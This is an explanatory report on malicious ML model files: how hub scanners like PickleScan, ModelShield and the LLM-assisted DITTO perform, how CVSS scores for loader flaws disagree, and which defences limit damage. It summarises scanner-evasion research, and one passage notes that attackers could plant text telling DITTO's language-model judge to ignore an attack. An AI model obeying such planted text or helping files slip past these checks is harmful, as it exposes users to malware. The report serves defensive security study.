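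Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the 252 benign and 84 malicious models from the PickleBall study. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious models. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those just printed a message. Nine needed Windows or a Python package that the test machine lacked, four contained mistakes that stopped them from working, and one turned out to be harmless. ModelShield caught five more once the missing packages were installed.

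Whether the 23 count as failures depends on what the scanner is for. A user who wants to know whether a file will steal passwords can ignore one that prints a greeting, but a hub has more reason to care because the author could replace the greeting with a real attack. The more serious limitation, illustrated by the Windows files, is that a dynamic scanner detects only what a file does during the test, on the test machine.

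ModelShield also scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. One opened a reverse shell and had gone undetected for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 and ModelScan 29%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed.

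ModelShield's patterns are a denylist of behaviour, so they might miss a new kind of attack. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a scanner that instead lists what a model should do while it loads, trains or makes predictions, and flags anything else. This is practical because models built with the same framework interact with the operating system in much the same ways. The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, and reported no misses and almost no false alarms. They counted only behaviour meant to compromise the machine as malicious, so failing to flag a file that just prints a message presumably wouldn't have counted as a miss.

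### How lists of functions fail

A denylist catches only the functions its developers thought to include. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete denylist is impossible in practice because it would have to cover almost every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the firm uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and none of the scanners there flagged it.

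An allowlist can stop attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless models that use libraries the list doesn't cover. Machine learning libraries change constantly, so the list always needs updating.

PickleScan uses both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither, which happens often. Qin and colleagues found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 of the 9,544 pickle-based files in their survey of popular new repositories. The Hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless.

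Most of those 21 were YOLO models that use `getattr`. YOLO models use this function to fetch the method that processes an image, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin point out in *SafePickle* (2026) that scanners of this type can detect which functions a file uses but not how it uses them. Adding `getattr` to the denylist therefore produces false alarms, and removing it lets some attacks through.

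Researchers have also built malicious files to get past scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 22 routes by which five machine learning libraries can end up loading a pickle, and no scanner tested covered more than three. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that its strongest attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

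These figures show what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often scanners miss the malware in circulation, much of which is crude. Several of these scanners are free, so an attacker can check a file against them before publishing it.

### A test of Hugging Face's labels

To test the Hub's scanners, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an attack file for each of the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. They did this with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Each file opened a command shell, and they did not disguise any of the files. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer (the layer type that can contain Python code), a malicious one, or none.

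The antivirus program ClamAV found no issue with any of the files. PickleScan reported "not a pickle" for all of them, including one that was a pickle. The table shows the label that users saw and the results from the two commercial scanners, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's.

| Uploaded file | Guardian | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, command disguised as a layer (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
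| Keras, safe mode switched off from inside the file (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| Keras HDF5, malicious Lambda layer (CVE-2025-9905) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, two attacks (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with a Skops file name (CVE-2025-54886) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
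| .keras and HDF5, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras and HDF5, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The results for the two Skops files are the most worrying. Hugging Face introduced Skops as a safer alternative to pickle, but none of the scanners supported the format. The Hub still labelled both files "Safe", when "not scanned" would have been accurate. The wording matters because most people in the researchers' survey found a hub's scanning reassuring.

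The final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This policy worked well for the first Keras attack, which only Guardian caught. Protect AI had added rules for such attacks after the flaw became public, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian says the tool also benefits from reports by bounty hunters. But the policy also gave the harmless Lambda models the label "Unsafe". Guardian called their Lambda layers suspicious, yet found no issue with a malicious one.

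The test used only one or two files of each kind, which is enough to find gaps but not to measure error rates. The companies may have closed some of these gaps since. In October 2025, Hugging Face announced another scanning service, VirusTotal, which combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal may not help much with malicious pickles. Ohayon and colleagues looked up 79 of them in its records and found detections for fewer than 8%, though they didn't upload the files for a fresh scan.

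### Why published scores disagree

Three research groups have measured how well the main open-source scanners work. Ali and Case tested them on the PickleBall models, as did Ohayon and colleagues, though their file counts differ slightly. Qin and colleagues combined those models with several hundred others. Each cell gives the share of malicious files that the scanner caught, followed by the share of benign files that it wrongly flagged.

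| Scanner | Ali and Case | Ohayon and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 94%, 6% | 97%, 7% | 100%, 29% |
| ModelScan | 89%, 6% | 100%, 100% | 92%, 5% |
| Fickling | 2%, 100% | 88%, 43% | 99%, 99.5% |

Some of the differences come from the methods. The groups used different versions of the scanners, and Ohayon and colleagues credited ModelScan with a detection whenever it reported any issue. Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner couldn't process, which improves ModelScan's results because it failed on about a fifth of their collection.

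Ohayon and colleagues assembled a second collection of 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, and PickleScan flagged every benign file. PickleScan's measured false-alarm rate can therefore range from 6% to 100%, depending on which models the testers pick.

Fickling's results also depend on its settings. With its default allowlist, which permits only a few basic types, it flagged nearly every real model that Qin and colleagues tested. Trail of Bits has a longer allowlist for machine learning, which users have to turn on. The firm compiled it from the imports in 3,000 popular pickle files, leaving out imports that could run code, change objects, import further functions or load another pickle. In the firm's own test, Fickling with this list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy because the firm created the malicious files by adding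 attacks to the clean ones, and the clean ones came from Hugging Face, as did the 3,000 files used to build the list.

Ohayon and colleagues tried to avoid lists altogether with SafePickle, a scanner that counts how often each pickle instruction appears in a file and uses machine learning to classify the file from those counts. It wrongly flagged about 3% of benign files from the collection it was trained on, but 39% of the benign PickleBall models, which it hadn't seen. The scanner seems to have learned patterns specific to its training collection as well as signs that a pickle is malicious.

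### Checking how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues designed their own scanner, DITTO, to distinguish harmless uses of a function from malicious ones. They had first tested PickleScan on 706 benign models, and it flagged 177 of them (25.1%). DITTO examines a file in four stages:

1. It lets the relevant library, such as PyTorch, open the file and find the pickle inside, then takes over before the pickle runs. This avoids the problem of a scanner looking in a different place from the loader.
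2. It simulates the pickle machine. Routine instructions work normally, but DITTO only records what the risky ones would have done.
3. It discards the parts of the record that involve only functions on PyTorch's allowlist. This removes almost 90% of the text on average.
4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model or doing something else.

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. Over three runs, it caught all the malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%. For the YOLO models, it correctly identified `getattr` as fetching an ordinary part of the network. DITTO also gives the user the reasons for its verdict and the relevant instructions, which is more helpful than a warning that a file contains a "dangerous import".

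These are the best results of any static scanner in the study, but they depend heavily on the language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, apparently because it classified obvious demonstrations that did no real damage as safe. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms over the three runs, it described the file's behaviour as harmless but still labelled the file malicious.

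The sample of 92 malicious files is also small. Even if it were a random sample of all malicious pickles, which it wasn't, a scanner that caught every file in it could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Attackers also haven't yet had much reason to target DITTO. An obvious way to evade it would be to include text that tells the language model to ignore the attack. DITTO still detected the attack when the researchers tried a simple version of this, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

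DITTO took an average of 4.2 seconds per file on a laptop, compared with 0.2 seconds for PickleScan. Scanning the survey's 9,544 pickle files would take about 11 hours with DITTO and half an hour with PickleScan. A hub could easily run DITTO on popular models. However, DITTO, PickleScan and Fickling read only pickles, so none of them would have examined the chat templates in November's malicious GGUF files.

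### What one alert means

A scanner's false-alarm rate matters more when malicious files are rare. Suppose only one of the 9,544 pickle files is malicious, and PickleScan and DITTO would both catch it. Each scanner also wrongly flags some of the 9,543 harmless files.

| | PickleScan | DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless files flagged | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms | About 2,395 | About 67 |
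| Chance that a flagged file is the malicious one | 1 in 2,396 | 1 in 68 |

A single PickleScan alert is therefore probably false. It raises the chance that the file is malicious about fourfold, from 1 in 9,544. That is a reason to find out which function triggered the alert and what the file does with it, but it isn't enough to conclude that the author is an attacker. A DITTO alert raises the chance about 140-fold and deserves much more attention, but it too would usually be false.

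The assumption of one malicious file is only illustrative. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, which would suggest about four among the 9,544 files here. The chance that an alert is correct would then be about 1 in 600 for PickleScan and 1 in 18 for DITTO. These figures are rough because ModelShield scanned new uploads in many formats, whereas the 9,544 files are pickles from popular repositories.

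The 25.1% is also slightly too high for this purpose, because the 706 models used to calculate it included the 21 that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe", and PickleScan flagged all of those. Without them, the rate is 22.8%, which would still mean almost 2,200 false alarms.

Nobody can investigate thousands of alerts by hand, and people who see many false ones tend to stop reading them. JFrog (2025) reported that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face were labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and that users were ignoring the label. False alarms are also a nuisance for publishers. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, asks how to challenge an "unsafe" warning on one of its own models. The reply refers CIRCL to Hugging Face's documentation, which gives an email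 address for such cases.

A clean result also calls for caution, but for a different reason. Most files that pass a scan are harmless, but so are most unscanned files. The malicious files that pass are likely to include those from careful attackers who tested them against the same scanners first.

### The vendors' case for scanning

Like the academic researchers, JFrog complains about false alarms. It analysed all the models Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, but other evidence supports the figure. Ohayon and colleagues put the share at about 98%, and Qin and colleagues found no real threat among their 21 "unsafe" files.

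Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog confirms that the company built its scanner to reduce these errors. The scanner extracts any code from the model, converts it back into readable form and checks what the code does with functions such as `getattr`. JFrog says this eliminates 96% of the false alarms on the Hub. It also criticised other scanners for flagging every model with a Lambda layer, but its own scanner labelled harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" in the upload test.

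As long as Hugging Face uses the most severe scanner result as the Hub's final label, a more accurate scanner can't correct another scanner's false alarm. If PickleScan marks a harmless model "unsafe" and JFrog finds no issue, the Hub still labels it "unsafe". Users see JFrog's result only if they open the individual results.

*4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, that would be nearly 4% of repositories, about a hundred times the share that ModelShield found malicious a year later. Most of the 51,700 models were therefore probably not attacks. Many may only have contained features that could run code, which is still useful to know.

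Neither Hugging Face nor JFrog presents scanning as sufficient protection. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. JFrog recommends a second layer of protection, and it sells a proxy server that stops a company's machines from downloading models considered dangerous. The proxy can block a malicious model that an apparently safe one tries to download while loading.

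The benefit of a second scanner depends on how a company combines the two, although JFrog says two layers are "always better than one". If either scanner can block a file, the company will catch more attacks but also have more false alarms. If it runs PickleScan on everything and DITTO only on the files that PickleScan flags, it will have few false alarms, and DITTO would need less than three hours for the 9,544 files. But DITTO, the better scanner, would never check the files that PickleScan misses.

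## How security firms rate the risk

Flaws in software that opens model files usually get a severity score, which affects how quickly companies fix them. According to the security firm Flashpoint, many organisations install updates outside their normal schedule only for "Critical" flaws, so a small difference in the score can leave a machine vulnerable for months instead of days.

### From a private report to a public record

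A researcher can report a flaw directly to the maintainers or through a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports. Protect AI acquired one such programme, huntr, in 2023 and turned it towards AI software. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative covers software of all kinds. The kernel flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-4372, went through huntr, and Pluto Security gives this timeline:

1. Pluto Security reported the flaw to huntr on February 23, 2026.
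2. huntr's automated system mistakenly closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. Pluto Security then sent a private report through GitHub.
3. A Hugging Face maintainer proposed a repair on March 2, under the public title "Fix kernels security issue". Hugging Face released it two days later.
4. Later in March, huntr reopened the report and confirmed the flaw. Hugging Face reduced the severity score from the 9.6 that Pluto Security had proposed to 7.8.
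5. huntr published the CVE on May 24, 81 days after the repair.

Withholding the details of a flaw gives users time to update before attackers learn how it works. In this case users had little reason to hurry, because the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" only in passing, among routine kernel fixes. An attacker watching the project could meanwhile have worked out the flaw from the public code change.

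Some reports never lead to a fix. The Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw in transformers' checkpoint conversion to another organisation's bounty programme in October 2025. The vendor rejected the report a month later, and the Zero Day Initiative published the flaw in December without a fix. Its only advice was to restrict use of the product. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14926*, which appears to cover the same flaw, more helpfully advises users to convert checkpoints only from trusted sources, or else to do so in an isolated environment.

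Organisations called CVE numbering authorities issue CVE identifiers, write the descriptions and often supply scores. They include huntr, JFrog and HiddenLayer. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10156 (GCVE-0-2025-10156)* (2025) shows that JFrog issued the identifier for a flaw in PickleScan, a competing scanner. A security firm can therefore find a flaw, issue its identifier, score it and publicise it, as HiddenLayer did with the flaws it found in MLflow.

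Other bodies may then add their own scores. The main one is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. Engelberg and Lanyado (2026) explain in *When "Critical" Loses Context* that in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE because there were too many. It now covers flaws that attackers have exploited and those in certain critical software or software used by the federal government. The cybersecurity agency CISA also scores some records that arrive without a score.

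### How the formula works

To calculate a CVSS 3.1 score, an analyst answers eight questions. Three are about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Four are about how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether the attack depends on special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether someone else must do something. The eighth, called scope, is whether the attack affects something under separate security control from the vulnerable component.

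Each answer has a fixed weight. If the scope is unchanged and there is some damage, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)), where C, I and A are the weights for the three kinds of damage.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction.
- Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

A malicious model that runs any program can do serious damage of all three kinds. The weight for serious damage is 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The table adds the exploitability for an easy attack that requires no account. The weights in each product are in the same order as in the formula.

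| Case | Exploitability | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model, "local" access | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83 | 7.71 | 7.8 (High) |
| Malicious model, "network" access | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 (High) |
| Server flaw, nobody else has to act | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 (Critical) |

The Critical band starts at 9.0. A flaw that needs the victim to open something always scores below that while the scope is unchanged, however much damage it does. If the analyst decides the scope has changed, the formula uses a slightly different impact calculation and multiplies the total by 1.08. The "network" case then scores 9.6, which is the score Pluto Security originally proposed for the kernel flaw.

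### Is a downloaded model a local attack?

The CVSS definition of a "local" attack, reproduced in the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator*, includes tricking a legitimate user into opening a malicious document. This counts as local because the attacker has no network connection to the vulnerable program. The flaw would work the same way if the victim had received the file on a USB stick.

Flashpoint objects that people who send malicious files are rarely near the victim's machine. It also complains that CVSS version 3 scores a malicious PDF lower than a typical local privilege escalation, in which someone already on a machine gains extra rights. Flashpoint puts the escalation at 8.4, which assumes that the attacker needs no account. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score falls to 7.8, the same as for the PDF. Even then, few companies would consider the two equally urgent, since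 a stranger can send the PDF to thousands of people.

Tripwire found two contradictory statements in the official guidance from FIRST, the group that maintains CVSS. The user guide for version 3.0 said that flaws requiring a user to download malicious content should count as local, while an official example counted a malicious PDF as a network attack. The *User Guide* for version 3.1 describes new guidance for cases that analysts had found ambiguous.

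For machine learning software, the choice between "local" and "network" reasonably depends on what the vulnerable program does. A program that reads a pickle already on the disk is much like one that opens a document, so "local" fits. Transformers is more like a web browser, because the same call that loads a model can also download it. In the kernel flaw, the library then also downloaded the attacker's code. "Network" fits that behavior better, which would make the score 8.8 rather than 7.8.

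Analysts haven't applied this distinction, or any other, consistently. huntr called the kernel flaw "critical" but scored it 7.8, with local access, according to its record as reproduced by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. Ten days later, huntr published CVE-2026-5241, the LightGlue flaw, and chose network access, although both flaws let a downloaded configuration file bypass the remote-code flag in the same library. OSV also lists network access for the diffusers flaw CVE-2026-44513, which is scored 8.8. A related diffusers flaw scores only 7.5 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) because the analyst rated the attack as more complex.

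NVD gave PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434 a score of 9.8. The inputs to that score, which Pluto Security reproduces, include a rating of no user interaction required. For the same flaw, that rating is reasonable for a service that automatically loads whatever strangers upload, but not for a researcher who downloads a model and opens it.

### One flaw with three scores

The LightGlue flaw has three official scores. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records those from huntr and NVD, and Red Hat lists its own. All three organisations agreed on network access, a necessary action by the victim, a changed scope, and serious damage to confidentiality and integrity. They disagreed on the rest:

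| | Red Hat | huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the attack | High | High | Low |
| Account the attacker needs | Ordinary account | None | None |
| Damage to availability | None | None | High |
| Score | 7.7 (High) | 8.0 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

NVD's availability rating is the most convincing, because an attacker who can run any program can also delete files or shut the machine down. Low complexity also seems right, since the victim only has to load the attacker's model. Red Hat may have counted the hub account needed to publish a model as a required privilege, but anyone can open an account, and the metric concerns access to the victim's system.

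The changed scope is harder to justify. The attacker's code gets the permissions of the user who loaded the model, and transformers already had those permissions. NIST's analysts rejected a changed scope for one of HiddenLayer's flaws because they saw no sign that the attack crossed a security boundary, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025). If NVD had applied the same reasoning here, its other answers would have produced a score of 8.8, the same as for the diffusers flaw.

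Red Hat says that scores can differ because vendors build and ship the same open-source component in different ways. That may explain some differences between companies, but not the confusion in secondary databases. OSV shows 7.7, with the same answers as Red Hat. TuxCare, which supplies security updates, shows huntr's score of 8.0 beside NVD's answers, which give 9.6. The security firm Checkmarx shows 9.6 but labels it "High". Two companies with the same software and update policy could reasonably treat the flaw differently because they use different databases.

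### What the firms sell

Most of the firms that publish this research sell protection against the risks they describe, so an alarming discovery is good publicity for them. Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, sells the Guardian scanner. HiddenLayer sells tools for scanning and protecting AI models. JFrog sells a platform for storing, checking and distributing software, and it promoted that platform in the same press release that announced it had found 495 malicious AI models (JFrog, 2026).

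These interests probably affect the presentation more than the technical findings. Other researchers can test whether a file runs code, and a maintainer's fix often confirms the flaw, as Hugging Face's did for the one Pluto Security reported. Readers find it harder to judge how likely an attack is, and firms often present the worst case. For the Deep Lake flaw, JFrog described an attack on a web application open to strangers but didn't estimate how many such applications exist.

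Maintainers, unlike security firms, have an incentive to rate flaws as less severe, because a critical flaw embarrasses them. Hugging Face lowered the score of the kernel flaw, which was in its own software, to 7.8. That score is still defensible, because it follows from a literal reading of the definition of "local".

Security firms mostly agree with NIST in the available comparisons, which don't suggest that the firms always exaggerate. NIST compared HiddenLayer's answers with its own for 32 vulnerabilities, and 237 of 256 (92.6%) matched. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JFrog as of 02/04/2025* (2025) reports 84.9% agreement for JFrog. HiddenLayer's answers give a higher score than NIST's for CVE-2024-45856 (9.0 compared with 5.4) and a lower one for CVE-2024-27319 (4.4 compared with 9.1). The difference for CVE-2024-27319 is largely because NIST's analysts lacked information and assumed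 the worst.

Raters can also agree on scores that are inconsistent. HiddenLayer and NIST both classified ten MLflow flaws as involving network access and two other flaws requiring a user's action as local, so the first group scores 8.8 and the second 7.8.

JFrog sells a service that helps companies decide which flaws to ignore, so it has a commercial reason to argue that other people's scores are too high. In *Where Severity Scores Go Wrong*, JFrog reports that it reassessed NVD's critical vulnerabilities in 2025 and lowered the ratings of 96% of them, as well as 65% of the high ones. In Enterprise Security Tech (2025), JFrog's research head, Shachar Menashe, accused scoring organisations of a "clear pattern" of inflating scores.

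These percentages measure disagreement with JFrog, and they cover all kinds of software. Sonatype, which also sells supply-chain security, judged 62% of NVD's scores too high and 34% too low, according to BetaNews' *CVE system struggling to keep pace with modern development*. Both firms think NVD's scores are unreliable, but a company using only JFrog's figures would expect nearly all the errors to be in one direction.

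JFrog's individual examples are stronger evidence because readers can check them against the code. Engelberg and Lanyado of JFrog examined six flaws that CISA had rated Critical in August 2026, all in Spring, a Java application framework. One flaw could only exhaust a program's memory, and the fix just moved a counter. The Spring project had scored it 4.3, but CISA gave it 9.8, assuming that an attacker could also read and change data.

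Engelberg and Lanyado conclude that the maintainers' scores should normally take precedence, because maintainers know the code and the conditions for an attack. But they also found that Spring had scored one of the six too low. A company therefore has good reason to start with the maintainers' score, but it still needs to check whether they left out any serious consequences.

### Why downloads are not victims

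Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in the roughly 27 weeks before the fix, and described them all as exposed if the user encountered a malicious configuration. But the attack also required the kernels package, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times in that period. Even if every kernels download accompanied a vulnerable version of transformers, that would be about 0.7% of the 232 million.

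The smaller number is also an unreliable count of vulnerable machines. Repeat installations inflate it, and a single nightly build job could account for 187 downloads over the 187 days that the flaw was in released versions. It can also miss machines. Pluto Security notes that Hugging Face's reference container files include the kernels package. A company can download the package once, build it into a container image, and run that image on hundreds of machines without adding to PyPI's count.

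An attacker can compromise a vulnerable machine only if someone uses it to load a malicious model. CISA's entry in the kernel flaw's record, dated two days after publication, lists no known exploitation. Attackers may have used the flaw without anyone noticing, but the download figures can't show how often.

The same problem affects every large package. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) counts 9.8 trillion downloads across four package registries, or more than 1,000 per person on Earth, and attributes part of the total to automated traffic and repeated downloads of the same files.

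Pluto Security argues that the need for the kernels package concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because the people who install it tend to run powerful machines with valuable credentials. Those people are plausibly valuable targets, but the requirement also reduced the number of people at risk, since anyone without the package was safe from this attack.

Firms can also drop the caveats when they repeat each other's figures. Pluto Security cites the download count of Open-OSS/privacy-filter as proof that a clumsy attack can reach a huge audience, although HiddenLayer had doubted that count.

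Download counts are more useful for comparing versions of the same package, because repeated downloads affect both counts. Patched versions of transformers didn't overtake vulnerable ones in downloads until April 5, 32 days after the release. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security blames the late CVE. That may be part of the reason, but many projects also pin their dependencies to old versions, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with a well-publicised patch.

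### Fifteen critical flaws against two

In November 2024, JFrog reported that MLflow had accumulated 15 critical CVEs in two years, while Jenkins, a long-established program for automating software builds, had two. Both programs often hold credentials for other systems. JFrog attributed MLflow's higher count to the immaturity of machine learning software.

The flaws themselves support this, since many of those JFrog found in machine learning projects were simple and familiar, such as failing to check file paths properly or enforce permissions. In Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, a user whose account an administrator had deleted could still run commands on the server because the program accepted the old login token. Experienced server developers know to test for such mistakes, and careful reviewers would probably have found many of them earlier.

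But a CVE count also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. JFrog had spent months searching machine learning projects, and huntr was paying others to do the same. Researchers had been examining Jenkins for much longer, so they may have found its easier flaws before the two-year period began. If so, MLflow's total reflects older flaws that had gone unnoticed until researchers started looking.

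The count also depends on how people divide flaws into CVEs. HiddenLayer's ten CVEs for MLflow mostly cover the same unsafe loading in code for different types of model. Those flaws score 8.8, so they wouldn't be among the 15 critical ones, but they show how one design decision can lead to several CVEs. Much of Jenkins's functionality is in plugins with their own CVEs, and JFrog doesn't say whether it included them. Counting only critical flaws also makes the comparison depend on scores that can change if a scorer answers one question differently.

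Immaturity and increased attention probably both contributed. A better comparison would measure how many serious flaws researchers found for the same effort, and how long each flaw had been in the code. The figures are good evidence that MLflow needed urgent repairs, but without those measurements they are weak evidence that it was seven times as dangerous as Jenkins.

### Evidence about likely attacks

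CVSS measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how likely it is to be attacked. Patch Day Alert's *Everything is critical, so nothing is critical* reports that 39% of the CVEs published in 2025 were rated High or Critical. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities contained about 1,484 entries at the end of that year, less than 0.5% of all CVEs. A company that treats every High rating as an emergency will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

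A flaw's presence on CISA's list is the clearest reason to act quickly, and the list includes the MLflow server flaw that attackers used in August 2026. For flaws that aren't on the list, companies can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On September 2, the EPSS estimate for the kernel flaw was 0.48%, higher than for about 40% of other CVEs, according to GCVE.

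CISA also answers three questions about many new CVEs. For the kernel flaw, it recorded that there was no exploitation, that an attack couldn't easily be automated, and that a successful attack would give total control of the affected software. For the LightGlue flaw, GCVE shows the same answers, except that a demonstration of the attack was public.

All these measures depend on someone observing attacks. An internet-facing server receives the attacker's requests, and security companies can run decoy servers to record them. A malicious model runs on someone's laptop, where the owner may never notice it. An estimate for a client-side flaw may therefore be low partly because attacks went unnoticed.

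CVSS lets a company adjust a score to its own circumstances. If an MLflow server is reachable only from inside the company, an analyst might change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", meaning that the attacker has to be on the same local network. This would lower the score of a server flaw from 9.8 to 8.8. The same change makes no sense for a malicious model on Hugging Face, because the victim downloads it through the firewall.

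### JFrog's contextual analysis

As an alternative, JFrog uses contextual analysis to determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw under realistic conditions. Its researchers give each CVE their own severity rating. According to JFrog's documentation, they consider how easily attackers could exploit the flaw, whether any have already done so, and how much damage would follow. They also record which functions are vulnerable and which settings make an attack harder or impossible, so a company can compare these conditions with its own software.

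JFrog illustrates the approach with ten flaws in Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. An attacker can exploit any of the ten only after using a separate flaw to change the default properties of JavaScript objects. To demonstrate one, JFrog had to combine Axios with a version of another library that was more than seven years old. NVD rated two of the ten Critical, while JFrog rated both Medium. JFrog's argument is persuasive here, because a company whose software lacks the separate flaw isn't exposed.

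For the kernel flaw, a company could ask:

1. Is the installed version of transformers between 4.56.0 and 5.2.x?
2. Is the kernels package installed on the same machine?
3. Does anyone use that machine to load models from strangers?
4. Which credentials and systems could the attacker's code reach?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the attack can't happen, and software can check both automatically. The third is harder to check. Loading models is the main purpose of the transformers library, so an analysis that looks only for calls to the vulnerable function would mark almost every user as exposed. Whether the model comes from a stranger depends on the model's name, which a data scientist may not type into a notebook until after the analysis has run.

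The fourth question can raise or lower the priority. A vulnerability scored 9.6 can wait for the next routine update if it is on an isolated test machine with no credentials, while one scored 7.8 needs to be fixed quickly on a build server that can publish the company's models.

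## Defences and what each one stops

The harm a malicious file can do depends largely on what its code can reach from the machine that opens it. A company can limit that access without knowing which flaw or file an attacker will use. Other defences try to keep malicious files and packages out, and each stops only some attacks.

### Loading unknown models in isolation

Pluto Security recommends loading models in containers that have no access to the host machine's credentials, no outgoing network connection and as few file permissions as possible. The usual loading function in transformers also downloads the model, so a team has to separate the two jobs:

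1. One machine downloads the files without opening them.
2. The team copies the files into a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, keys or private data.
3. The team loads and tests the model there with the network off.

Loading models in an isolated environment with no sensitive data and no outbound network access doesn't stop an attacker's code from running, but it limits the damage from pickle code, loader flaws and poisoned configurations, even if nobody recognises the attack.

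Containers share the host's operating system kernel, and JFrog notes that any Linux kernel flaw that gives a local user extra privileges can also let code escape from a container. A virtual machine is harder to escape because it runs its own kernel, but it uses more memory and makes sharing a GPU more difficult.

Isolation becomes harder once a model is in daily use, because the model then needs real data and often a network connection, and malicious code can use both. Companies therefore also need to watch for unusual behaviour. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig credits this kind of monitoring with catching the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

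### Limits on network traffic and credentials

An infostealer has to send the stolen data somewhere. A company can make this harder by letting its machines connect only to approved addresses. The same rule stops malware from downloading its main program from an unapproved site.

The approved addresses usually have to include Hugging Face, however, which attackers have used both to deliver malware and to collect stolen data.

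A thief can do less with a stolen credential if it expires soon and grants few permissions. A developer who only downloads models needs no more than a read-only hub token, which a thief can't use to alter anything. The attacker who broke into LiteLLM's systems in October 2026 used a key that the company had exposed more than four months earlier, and which would no longer have worked if it had been set to expire after a day.

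PyPI offers short-lived credentials through trusted publishing. A project registers its build service with PyPI, and the service obtains a new token for each release instead of storing a permanent one. More than 50,000 projects used the system by the end of 2025, according to PyPI (2025), and it accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads. It works only with certain build services, including GitHub's and GitLab's. An attacker inside a running build can still steal a short-lived token and use it immediately.

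### Safer formats and exact versions

A company can stop pickle attacks in model files by requiring weights-only formats such as safetensors. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the security agencies of eight countries, recommends these formats and safe loading settings, and says they "rarely have significant downsides".

That is fair for new models, but some popular older ones are available only as pickles. Users can convert them, but this may require loading the pickle, which is best done in isolation.

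A weights-only format such as safetensors protects only the weights, so a repository that uses it can still contain a poisoned configuration or custom Python code. Düzgün notes that such a repository also keeps its chat template in a separate text file, so the misleading templates found in GGUF models would work there too.

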